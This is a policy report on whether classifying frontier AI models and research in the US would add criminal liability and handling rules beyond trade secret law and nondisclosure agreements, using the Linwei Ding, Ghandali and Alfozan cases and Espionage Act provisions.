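# What Classifying AI Would Add to Trade Secrecy: Criminal Penalties, Clearances and Need-to-Know Rules

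## What classification is and how AI secrets are lost

Classification is how the United States government marks information as secret on national security grounds and restricts who may have it. It covers war plans, intelligence sources and codes, and also a good deal of science and engineering. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models at any given time and the research behind them, has developed largely outside this system. Private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build the models and protect them roughly as other firms protect a valuable formula. They rely on trade secret law, which protects commercially valuable information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret, and on nondisclosure agreements, in which employees and partners promise not to reveal what they learn.

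Some writers think this is far from enough. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in Situational Awareness' *lock down the labs*, complains that the leading labs treat security as an afterthought, and wants an immense effort to keep their research secrets and models from foreign states. Others have discussed a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* puts security at the center of any such project. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures. They consider it unacceptably dangerous but list limited proliferation among its advantages. A government project like this would very likely classify its work, as the Manhattan Project did.

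### What the government does when it classifies something

The rules are in Executive Order 13526, President Barack Obama's order on classified national security information, which appears in full in the White House's *21st Century Government*. An official may classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has "original classification authority", the power to make something secret in the first place.
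2. The government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. One of these covers scientific, technological or economic matters relating to national security.
4. The official judges that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

This authority belongs to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials the President designates. They can delegate it in writing to other government officials. Company executives do not have it. A contractor or licensee who produces information that seems to need classifying must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it.

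The three classification levels depend on the expected harm from disclosure. Confidential is for information whose disclosure could cause damage, Secret for serious damage, and Top Secret for "exceptionally grave damage". The order bars officials from classifying basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security, and from using classification to restrain competition. If there is significant doubt about the need to classify information, they are supposed to leave it unclassified. Classification usually lasts ten years, but officials can extend it to 25, with narrow exceptions beyond that.

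The second condition is the difficult one for AI. A model that a company trained with its own money on its own machines does not obviously belong to the government or fall under government control. Work done under a government contract would meet the condition much more easily.

A person may have access to classified information only if a government agency has found them eligible (commonly called granting a security clearance), they have signed an approved nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their job. Classification therefore adds a clearance and a need-to-know requirement to the nondisclosure agreement.

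Classification also requires everyone with access to take training. Nobody may remove the material from official premises without authorization or take it to a new job. Anyone who copies or summarizes it must put the same markings on the new document, so a researcher's memo describing a classified training method would also be classified. Agencies must set procedures to keep unauthorized people out of computer systems that handle the material. Officials who share it outside the executive branch must ensure equivalent protection there, which is how the rules would apply to a company. For exceptional threats, a few senior officials can create a special access program, which restricts access to its own short list of people. These rules still apply after a leak, because unauthorized disclosure does not automatically declassify anything.

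The executive order contains very little about criminal penalties. It requires training to cover them, along with civil and administrative sanctions, but an executive order cannot create a crime. Congress defines the offenses in statutes, chiefly the Espionage Act.

### Restricted Data, secret from birth

The US Atomic Energy Act treats information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, called Restricted Data, as secret from the moment it exists. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that ordinary information is open until an official classifies it, while Restricted Data is secret without any decision, whether a government lab, a private firm or an undergraduate came up with it.

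The undergraduate was John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student who in 1976 designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information. According to Zhang and Henderson, the government classified his work. Three years later the journalist Howard Morland pieced together an account of the hydrogen bomb from interviews and public material for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government sued to stop publication. It conceded that the underlying science was public but argued that putting certain concepts together for the first time was dangerous. The judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction.

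An AI model could fall under this law only because of the nuclear information it contains. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a publicly released model might count as "born secret" if anyone could retrieve weapons information from it. If the model stays on its maker's servers behind a working filter, perhaps only the answers containing that information would count. The law doesn't cover a better way to train a language model, even if it matters to national security, and Congress would have to pass a new law to cover it.

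### A file and an idea

Arguments about "AI secrets" often conflate two quite different things to protect. Barnett and Scher rightly list security for each as a separate research question.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes them as billions of parameters that training has adjusted. They sit in files, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without its maker's permission or safeguards. Nobody carries them around in memory. As Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another's brains* notes, even a specialist who looked at the numbers would struggle to tell what sort of model they belonged to. (AI systems may be getting better at this. Researchers claimed in November 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had recognized from its weights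 that a model played the video game Pong, though the models in their examples were thousands of times smaller than Astra.)

To steal weights, somebody has to copy a very large file, so a company can limit who can reach the file, watch for big transfers, and encrypt it. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) reports on a scheme from the company OPAQUE that keeps weights encrypted until the receiving machine proves it meets the builder's conditions. The scheme is a vendor's developer preview and cannot distinguish an authorized key from one that an attacker has already extracted from the hardware, but nothing like it is even possible for an idea.

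The RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) defines algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods and design know-how that make AI systems materially better. Some of this knowledge is in code and documents, where the defenses for files still help. The rest is in people's heads. An insight can be one sentence long. A researcher who knows that a certain approach works, or that a tempting one fails, can tell someone over dinner without using the company's network, and will take that knowledge to their next employer whether or not anyone intends harm.

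Guarding insights therefore means guarding the people who know them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of effects on remote work, travel and communication. They leave open which insights deserve protection, since each organization has to weigh an insight's value and potential for misuse against the cost of protecting it. This makes any classification scheme difficult, because an official would have to draw the line in advance, in a field where people often discuss useful tricks and ordinary engineering in the same meeting.

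The legal category of trade secrets covers much more than weights and insights, as a Lawfare article on AI trade secrets notes, but people who want AI classified worry mainly about those two.

### Four ways to lose a secret

The first is the disloyal insider, a person with authorized access who takes or reveals the secret. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, counts insiders among the most significant risks to weights and intellectual property. Its best example is a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit, including custom hardware designs and software for training advanced AI. Anyone with authorized access is an insider, whatever their allegiance, including an employee on a foreign government's payroll or an impostor hired under false pretenses for a remote job.

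Secrets can be lost through publication as well as theft. An engineer may carelessly say too much in a conference talk or put the wrong code in a public repository. Some companies publish as a matter of policy. Open-weight developers release their models' weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3. CBS News reports that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter in July 2026 urging policymakers not to prohibit the practice. Scientists also publish by habit and find it hard to stop even in an emergency. Aschenbrenner recalls Edward Teller's account of trying to persuade Niels Bohr that fission research should continue but go unpublished, so that the Nazis wouldn't learn of it. The owner of a trade secret may publish it at any time, but a company may not publish validly classified information, even about its own invention.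 Nondisclosure agreements with its staff place no comparable restriction on the company itself.

State hacking is theft by outsiders, in which a foreign government's operators break into systems they are not authorized to use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it mentions other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email. I don't find the lack of public cases very reassuring, because a spy service that has copied a file has good reason to keep quiet about it, and the victim may never notice.

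That leaves independent rediscovery, where another group reaches the same result through its own research, without access to the secret. Outside the nuclear field, this breaks no promise or law. It threatens insights much more than weights, since a rival lab will never arrive at the same billions of numbers, though it may well train a model that is just as good. Distillation, training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, falls somewhere in between, because the imitator has used the product but has not seen the secret.

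### Where US policy stands

No publicly known presidential order had classified privately developed AI models by mid-November 2026. The closest is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2. It directs agencies to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's codebreaking and signals intelligence service, decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models".

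In this arrangement, the government's test is secret, but a model that scores high on it does not become classified as a result. Under a voluntary framework, developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, subject to confidentiality and insider-risk requirements. The order also disclaims any authority to require licenses, preclearance or permits to develop or release models.

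The framework is harder to judge because the White House has kept it private. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported in August that the framework had met its deadline but its contents were undisclosed. In mid-October, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, still described it as unreleased and called it a "de facto" licensing system. Participating companies may have accepted secrecy terms that outsiders cannot read.

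Nothing announced since then looks like classification. On September 29 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits, and on October 4 Trump announced an interagency "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Executive Order 14434, also of September 29, tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It puts no obligations on private parties, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating enforcement and advising on policy.

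Lawyers disagree about whether the government has the power to classify work that private companies did on their own, and how far the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits any such power. This report assumes the classification is valid in order to focus on what it would achieve.

### Three answers

This report examines the claim that criminal liability for disclosure is the main protection classification would add to trade secret law and nondisclosure agreements. The claim is appealing because a company can already restrict access, make its staff sign contracts and sue them after a disclosure, but it cannot send anyone to prison.

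The Google engineer was convicted of stealing trade secrets, so criminal liability for taking AI secrets already exists. Classification could extend that liability to more people or more kinds of disclosure, make the penalties heavier, or make the offense easier to prove.

A rival answer is that the handling rules matter more than the penalties. Classification requires background investigations, short access lists and separate networks, even under deadline pressure. These rules can prevent leaks, because a researcher who never saw a technique cannot leak it, while punishment comes only after the secret is lost. *AI Security Priorities* leans this way when it suggests that wider use of clearances, or "clearance-like" mechanisms, could improve compartmentalization at AI companies.

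A well-run company could arguably do most of what classification would add, including clearance-like controls, for itself. RAND's 2024 study of weight security made reducing the number of people with access a priority, and a company can do that without classification. But much depends on how well the company is run. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some developers have committed to securing their weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that some measures for protecting insights might require government support and years of preparation.

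The best safeguard may well depend on how a secret is lost. The threat of prison could strongly deter an engineer in California but have no effect on a hacker working for a foreign intelligence service. An access list doesn't stop a lab in another country from working out the same idea independently.

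## What trade secret law and nondisclosure agreements already cover

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 made trade secret theft a federal crime, and the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 let owners sue thieves in federal court. So classifying AI would add criminal liability for disclosing AI secrets only in cases these laws don't cover.

Both laws use the same definition of a trade secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must be valuable because others who could profit from it don't know it and can't easily find it out by proper means. Villasenor (2025) told Congress in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* that trade secrets can include an AI system's algorithm and source code, the way a company selects training data, and what its engineers learn from testing.

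Villasenor also thinks a company can own a secret that none of its staff understand. Suppose an AI system has developed an algorithm that nobody at the company can explain. A rogue employee gets the system to write out a description, leaves without reading it, and later uses it to build a rival product. It would be strange if the company had no claim against him just because its engineers hadn't understood the algorithm. The same reasoning should cover model weights, which nobody can read in any ordinary sense.

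"Reasonable measures" is a fairly forgiving standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), courts have accepted measures such as locked rooms, guards, confidentiality agreements and limiting access to people who need to know. The law therefore already gives companies a reason to adopt a mild version of the controls that come with classification, though these can be very mild. In a case about Goodyear's tire-making machines, an appeals court thought a jury could be satisfied with a fence, a checkpoint, and confidentiality rules for visitors and suppliers, which would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service.

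### The two crimes

The ordinary offense is theft of trade secrets, section 1832 of the federal criminal code. Prosecutors have to prove that:

1. the information was a trade secret connected to a product or service in interstate or foreign commerce;
2. the defendant knowingly took, copied, passed on or received it without authorization;
3. the defendant intended it to benefit someone other than the owner economically;
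4. the defendant intended to injure the owner, or knew that the theft would.

The maximum is ten years in prison for each count, plus a fine of $250,000 or twice the gain or loss, whichever is more.

To convict someone of stealing trade secrets, prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone profited or lost money, according to the Congressional Research Service. The injury element requires only that the thief knew the owner would suffer some disadvantage. Copying files counts as theft even if the thief never shows them to anyone. Attempts and conspiracies carry the same penalties as completed thefts.

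Courts disagree about what a defendant must know to be guilty of stealing a trade secret. The Justice Department holds that he must know the information is proprietary, meaning that it belongs to someone else, but need not know that it meets the legal definition of a trade secret. Some courts have required more knowledge than that.

Economic espionage, section 1831, is the more serious offense, with a maximum of 15 years and a $5 million fine for an individual. The thief must intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, or an organization or agent under its control. The benefit can be strategic or reputational as well as economic, and prosecutors don't have to prove intent to injure the owner. A benefit to a private company abroad counts only if that company's government controls or dominates it.

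Both offenses apply overseas if the thief is a US national or does something in the United States to further the theft. Judges can order that the secret be kept confidential during the trial, so prosecuting the thief does not require the company to publish its technology.

### Lawsuits and nondisclosure agreements

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the owner of a trade secret can sue anyone who acquires it by improper means. The owner can also sue anyone who uses or discloses the secret without consent and knew or should have known that it was stolen or confidential. The owner doesn't have to prove that the defendant intended anyone to profit.

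A court can order the defendant to stop, and award the owner its losses and any further profit the defendant made. If the theft was willful and malicious, the court can add up to twice that amount and award attorneys' fees. In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can have the material seized before the defendant hears about the lawsuit.

A company enforces a nondisclosure agreement by suing for breach of contract. Google's version appears in the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) of Linwei Ding, the engineer whose case comes next. Employees promise to hold confidential information in strict confidence, use it only for Google's benefit, keep no copies when they leave, and do no outside work that conflicts with Google's business. If someone breaks the agreement, the company can ask for a court order and compensation for losses it can prove. It generally can't get punitive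 damages, and it can't send anyone to jail.

A nondisclosure agreement can cover confidential information that falls short of being a trade secret, but it binds only the people who signed it. It also helps show that the company took reasonable measures to protect the information and that the employee knew it was confidential.

Lawsuits are limited by what the defendant can pay. If an engineer leaks a model that cost a fortune to train, a court could award enormous damages, but the company might collect only a house and some savings. Prison is still a threat to someone who could never pay for the damage. Court orders work well while the stolen file is on a single laptop, but they do very little once thousands of strangers have downloaded it.

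### Linwei Ding and Google

Ding joined Google in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains AI models. US Department of Justice prosecutors alleged that he began moving confidential files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022. He copied material into the Apple Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Less than a month after the transfers began, the head of Rongshu, a Chinese tech startup, emailed him about a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. A year later Ding had founded his own Chinese company, Zhisuan, which planned to build software for running AI supercomputers, and he had not told Google about either company.

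According to prosecutors, Google logged file transfers, restricted the most sensitive documents to staff whose jobs involved them, and alerted its security team if an employee's badge and login appeared in two different places. Even so, Google took more than 18 months to catch him.

In December 2023 Ding uploaded more files while he was in China, and this time Google noticed. He told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Then he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. On December 29 Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive, and only then did it find the earlier uploads. Camera footage showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024, the day before his flight.

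The ex-Google engineer took 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. At trial, prosecutors focused on 105 of them, which they sorted into seven categories of trade secrets about Google's AI chips and systems. For each category, they charged him with one count of theft and one of economic espionage.

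Ding's lawyers disputed that the documents were trade secrets. They told the jury that more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that some of the information was already in public patents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). They also said Ding had never used, transferred or sold any of the information. The jury convicted him on all 14 counts after three hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

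Judge Vince Chhabria later overturned half of that verdict. In June, he upheld the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, as MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) reports. But in August he acquitted Ding of economic espionage. One reason was that there was no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China had government ties, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

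Timing was a large part of the problem. Prosecutors based the theft counts on uploads that ended in spring 2023, but their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from the following autumn. According to Courthouse News, Chhabria told them it was "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October. Ding also downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, when his plans were much clearer, but Chhabria said prosecutors never presented that download to the jury as theft. *AI Security Priorities* describes Ding as convicted of stealing for China's benefit, which is now out of date.

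On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for the seriousness of the offense. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* adds that Ding must pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine. Each of the seven remaining counts carried a maximum of ten years, so the statutory maximum is a poor guide to how long a thief will serve.

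MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing. Hess (2026) reports in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that in October the government also sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding.

Prosecutors have had trouble with economic espionage charges in other cases too. A judge acquitted the state-owned chipmaker Fujian Jinhua after a trial without a jury, according to the Daily Journal's *Chinese chipmaker acquitted of economic espionage*. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* reports that the Justice Department dropped its case against the Pangang companies over a DuPont pigment in the middle of the trial. The charge can succeed, as it did against Dongfan Chung, a former Boeing engineer whose conviction an appeals court upheld in 2011. But stealing AI secrets and having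 plans in China does not necessarily amount to economic espionage, as what happened to Ding's jury verdict shows.

### Three engineers and a trip to Iran

In February 2026 a grand jury indicted Samaneh Ghandali, her sister Soroor Ghandali, and Samaneh's husband, Mohammadjavad Khosravi. The sisters had worked at Google and then at another technology company, and Khosravi worked at a third. The alleged secrets concern processor security and cryptography, not AI models, but the methods would work just as well on AI models.

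The US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* gives the prosecution's account. Samaneh Ghandali allegedly sent hundreds of Google files to channels on an outside messaging platform. Google's security systems detected her activity, and the company cut off her access in August 2023. She then signed a statement that she had not shared anything outside the company. Over the following months, prosecutors allege, she and Khosravi photographed hundreds of screens of confidential material. They also allege that she took about 24 photographs of Khosravi's work screen the night before the couple flew to Iran that December, and that the photographs were opened on one of her devices while she was there.

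A system that monitors file transfers can't detect someone photographing a screen with a phone. If the allegations are true, Google's detection worked and the couple switched to a method it didn't cover.

The charges are trade secret theft, conspiracy and obstruction. They do not include economic espionage, which would require proof about the Iranian government, not just about a trip to Iran. Obstruction carries up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum for trade secret theft. The allegations were unproven in February, when prosecutors gave this account.

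### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) identifies the suspect as Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at the company since July 2025. Security cameras had repeatedly shown him near the room, where he was not authorized to attend meetings. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* reports that the cameras allegedly caught him checking behind the television on October 5, and that security staff found a similar device in his unattended bag later that day.

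Senior officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security, but the charge is much narrower. It covers using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, and carries a maximum sentence of five years. The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* reports that prosecutors told the court in October that a member of the Saudi royal family had tried to recruit Alfozan for an AI project, and that more serious charges might follow. In a later filing, prosecutors described recordings of "what may be trade secrets", some of which Alfozan had uploaded to Dropbox. Engadget's *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* reports that Alfozan denies stealing secrets for Saudi Arabia.

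By late November, prosecutors had told the court that they knew of nothing to show Alfozan was a spy, a trade secret thief or an agent of another country, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. A week after that statement, they said they had found trade secret material on his computer, which is hard to reconcile with it. They also counted 540 recordings on one of his devices, dozens of them from OpenAI meetings. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond on November 24 and said there was "no spy story" for now. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty. Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’* gives January 20 as the trial date, though his lawyers want a delay. OpenAI has seen no sign that he improperly accessed model weights or source code, according to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*.

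With the interception charge, prosecutors don't have to prove that anything in the recordings was a trade secret, that Alfozan wanted anyone to profit, or that a foreign government was involved. Secretly recording the executives would have been a crime even if they had discussed nothing confidential. But the charge depends entirely on how the information was obtained, so it would not apply to an executive who sat in the same meeting and repeated everything to a rival.

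### What these laws leave out

The most basic gap in trade secret law is that owners remain free to publish their secrets. Villasenor points out that companies with "open" models usually release some information and hold back the more valuable parts. They make that choice for business reasons, though export controls restrict some transfers abroad. The owner also decides whether to sue, and a company embarrassed by a theft may prefer to keep quiet. If the company's security was bad enough, the information may not be a trade secret, and the thief may escape conviction for taking it.

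The Defend Trade Secrets Act also lets rivals work out a secret for themselves, because its definition of "improper means" expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. For example, a competitor can buy a chip and take it apart. Once enough competitors have found a technique, it becomes generally known and is no longer a trade secret.

Employees are free to leave and take their skills with them. Villasenor says an engineer who has spent five years developing algorithms may not take the algorithms when leaving, but may use the general knowledge and experience gained to write new ones elsewhere. He thinks this is good for the industry because so many startups begin this way. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters, also does not enforce most noncompete agreements.

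Trade secret law leaves a serious gap for algorithmic insights, because it is hard to tell whether a researcher's knowledge that some training method fails is a stolen secret or just experience. The Justice Department argues that memorizing a trade secret can count as theft. But the Congressional Research Service quotes the department's guidance that physical evidence of copying is helpful, because without it the defendant can argue that "great minds think alike". When the evidence is thin, the department suggests that the company may do better to file a civil suit.

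Even when there are files, prosecutors must prove that they contained trade secrets. Ding's jurors had to mark on the verdict form which documents qualified. His argument that Google hadn't protected the documents well enough failed, but it might have succeeded if the company's security had been worse. Model weights should be easier to defend as trade secrets than an insight that resembles several published papers. Prosecutors can partly avoid the need to prove that the information was a trade secret by charging an attempt or a conspiracy, because appeals courts have held that it's enough for the defendant to have believed it was one.

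Congress wrote an exception into trade secret law, section 1833(b), that protects a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It also allows disclosure in a court filing under seal. Employers are supposed to mention this protection in their confidentiality agreements, and one that doesn't may be unable to win extra damages and attorneys' fees from an employee it didn't notify. An OpenAI engineer who thinks the company is breaking the law can therefore show a lawyer the evidence, which the engineer couldn't simply do if the evidence were classified and the lawyer had no clearance. The protection does not cover telling a journalist, and it does not obviously help an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but legal to build.

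Section 1832 may not cover someone who leaks on principle. It requires an intent to benefit someone economically, and the Congressional Research Service says there is no violation without that intent. If an engineer posted a model's weights online because he believed that no company should control something so powerful, prosecutors could argue that he meant everyone who downloaded the model to benefit, and they might well succeed. The argument would be much weaker against someone who published a training technique to prove that a company had lied about its safety.

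The economic espionage law could apply if the leaker knew that a foreign government would benefit. Anybody who posts frontier weights online can guess that Chinese state laboratories will download them, but prosecutors may not be able to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew it. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, probably wouldn't cover a leaker who already had access to the weights, because the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people do not break it merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. Wire fraud might apply if the leaker used deception to get the file. If he already had access and wanted nothing for himself or anyone else, he would face a ruinous lawsuit but quite possibly would not go to prison.

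## The criminal liability that classification adds

An engineer who posted his company's model weights online because he thought nobody should control them might stay out of prison today. His risk would be much higher if the government had validly classified the weights. Even so, no US statute makes every leak of classified information a crime. Mulligan and Elsea (2023), attorneys at the Congressional Research Service, describe in *Criminal Prohibitions on Leaks and Other Disclosures of Classified Defense Information* a set of overlapping laws under which the charge depends on the information, who received it, and the leaker's state of mind. Britain's Official Secrets Act is much broader.

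In 2000 Congress passed a bill to criminalize all leaks of classified information, but President Bill Clinton vetoed it. *Senate Bill Would Make Leaks a Felony* (Aftergood, 2011) quotes from his veto message. Clinton feared that officials would avoid press briefings and public discussion if a badly chosen word could lead to a criminal referral, and that the law would discourage former officials from teaching and writing. Two years later Attorney General John Ashcroft told Congress he wasn't asking for a new law. He thought existing laws were enough to prosecute leakers, if the government could find them.

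Senator Benjamin Cardin tried again in 2011 with a bill that would have made it a felony for a government employee or contractor to disclose classified information in violation of a nondisclosure agreement, whether or not the person meant to harm the country. People who say that classification adds criminal liability to a nondisclosure agreement imagine almost exactly this law. Under the bill, courts would also have presumed that anything marked classified was properly classified, unless the defendant produced "clear and convincing evidence" that it wasn't. Aftergood thought that burden would be nearly impossible to meet. Since Congress never passed the bill, prosecutors would have to fit a leak of classified AI secrets into one of several narrower offenses.

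### Disclosing, keeping and losing defense information

The most important of these offenses are in section 793 of the federal criminal code (*Gathering, transmitting or losing defense information*), which is part of the Espionage Act of 1917. The section protects information "relating to the national defense" and never mentions classification. Every offense in it carries up to ten years in prison.

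Subsection (d) applies to people who have the material lawfully, such as a researcher with a clearance. They commit a crime if they willfully give it to anyone who isn't entitled to receive it, or willfully keep it after an official who is entitled to it demands it back.

Subsection (e) covers people whose possession is unauthorized. They too may not pass the material on, and they must hand it over even if nobody asks for it. An engineer who copies classified weights to a drive in his bedroom would probably fall under this subsection, because his clearance lets him use the file at work but not take it home.

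Acting "willfully" generally means knowing that the conduct is illegal. Neither subsection requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant expected money or wanted anyone else to profit.

Under subsection (f), a person entrusted with defense information commits a crime if, through gross negligence, he lets it be removed from its proper place, lost, stolen or destroyed. Mulligan and Elsea note that courts in other contexts have defined gross negligence as failing to take even slight care. Charges are rare, but Mulligan and Elsea cite two military convictions. One serviceman mixed two classified messages with his personal mail and left them in a desk drawer at a friend's home. Another put classified material in a gym bag with his belongings when he left his post, and didn't report it when he found it there.

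Trade secret law has no criminal penalty for carelessness. If a researcher leaves an unencrypted copy of a model's weights on a train, the company can fire him, but he hasn't committed trade secret theft, because he didn't knowingly take or disclose anything. If the weights were national defense information, he could in principle go to prison.

Subsection (f) also makes it a crime to know that defense information is missing or stolen and not promptly tell one's superior. A company can keep quiet about the theft of its own trade secrets, but if the weights were classified, an engineer entrusted with them who noticed the theft would have to report it to a superior. The statute's term, "superior officer", fits the military better than a company, and it is unclear whom a chief executive would have to tell.

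Under subsection (g), people who agree to break any of these rules face the same maximum penalty as if they had succeeded, provided at least one of them acts to carry out the plan.

### Spying, codes and government employees

Section 794, the law against what courts call "classic spying", covers giving defense information, directly or indirectly, to a foreign government or to one of its agents or citizens. The defendant must intend, or have reason to believe, that the information "is to be used" to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation. The maximum sentence is life in prison, except that a court can impose the death penalty in limited cases, such as when the offense led to the death of an American agent or directly concerned nuclear weapons, war plans or another "major element of defense strategy". Somebody would surely argue that a frontier model is such an element, though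 that seems a stretch for a model that also has everyday civilian uses.

Because the section covers foreign citizens as well as spies, a conversation with a colleague from abroad could qualify. The prosecution would still have to prove that the speaker had reason to believe the information would be used for a foreign nation's benefit, which is harder than proving that it could be used that way.

Several other laws do protect classified information by name, but each applies to a particular kind of information or person:

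- **Section 798** covers codes, cryptographic systems and communications intelligence. The defendant must act knowingly and willfully, and the disclosure must harm US interests or benefit a foreign government at US expense. The maximum is ten years. This would cover a model that an intelligence agency had trained to break ciphers much more readily than a general-purpose chatbot.
- **Section 1924** covers removing classified material. It applies to government employees, contractors and consultants who knowingly take the material and intend to keep it somewhere unauthorized. The maximum is five years. Nobody else has to see it.
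- **Section 783 of title 50** covers government employees who give classified information to someone they know, or have reason to believe, is a foreign agent. The agent commits a crime by receiving it. The maximum is ten years and a $10,000 fine, and the offender can never hold federal office again.

In a prosecution under section 783, the government doesn't have to show that it classified the documents properly, an appeals court held in *Scarbeck v. United States* (1962), according to Mulligan and Elsea. But the first part of section 783 wouldn't apply to an engineer at a private AI company, because he isn't a government employee. Section 1924 might not either, unless the company was working under a government contract. A national AI project that put researchers on the federal payroll would expose them to both.

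Prosecutors have also charged leakers with stealing government property, which carries up to ten years in prison. That charge would be harder to bring if the company still owned the weights.

### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act has its own offenses for disclosing Restricted Data. Someone who discloses it with intent to injure the United States or to help a foreign nation faces up to life in prison and a $100,000 fine. If the person only has reason to believe that the disclosure will have that effect, the maximum is ten years and $50,000. A separate offense applies to government employees and contractors who knowingly disclose Restricted Data to an unauthorized person. Prosecutors don't have to prove anything about harm for that offense, but it carries only a fine.

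These penalties matter for AI only if a model or its answers contain nuclear weapons information. Zhang and Henderson think a developer might then find it hard to deny having had reason to believe that disclosure was dangerous. AI companies repeatedly warn in public that their models could soon help people build nuclear and other weapons, and a prosecutor could cite those warnings in court. Zhang and Henderson also point out that in the *Progressive* case, the judge seemed to assume the publisher had "reason to believe" once the information looked harmful enough.

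### What counts as national defense information

Almost everything could relate to national defense, especially during a war, so courts have limited the Espionage Act by adding two requirements over several decades. The government must be keeping the information secret, and its disclosure must be potentially damaging to the United States or useful to an enemy.

The defendants in *Gorin v. United States* (1941) were a Soviet citizen and the US naval intelligence officer who had supplied him with the contents of more than fifty reports about Japanese activities in the United States. The Supreme Court upheld their convictions and interpreted "national defense" very broadly, to cover the armed forces and "related activities of national preparedness". But it also said that a conviction required an "occasion for secrecy" and bad faith by the defendants.

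Four years later, in *United States v. Heine*, Judge Learned Hand (1945) overturned the conviction of a man who had sent Germany publicly available information about American airplane production. Hand reasoned that if it is lawful to pass on what the armed services have published, it must also be lawful to pass on what they never thought worth withholding.

Samuel Loring Morison gave secret satellite photographs to a publisher. An appeals court upheld his conviction in *United States v. Morison* (1988). The trial judge had told the jury that to convict, it had to find that the photographs were "closely held", meaning not available to the public, and that disclosing them could cause damage or be useful to an enemy.

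In *United States v. Squillacote* (2000), the same appeals court held that a government document can be protected even if the facts in it are public. Foreign governments would like to know which of the many published estimates the US government believes, and such a document could show them.

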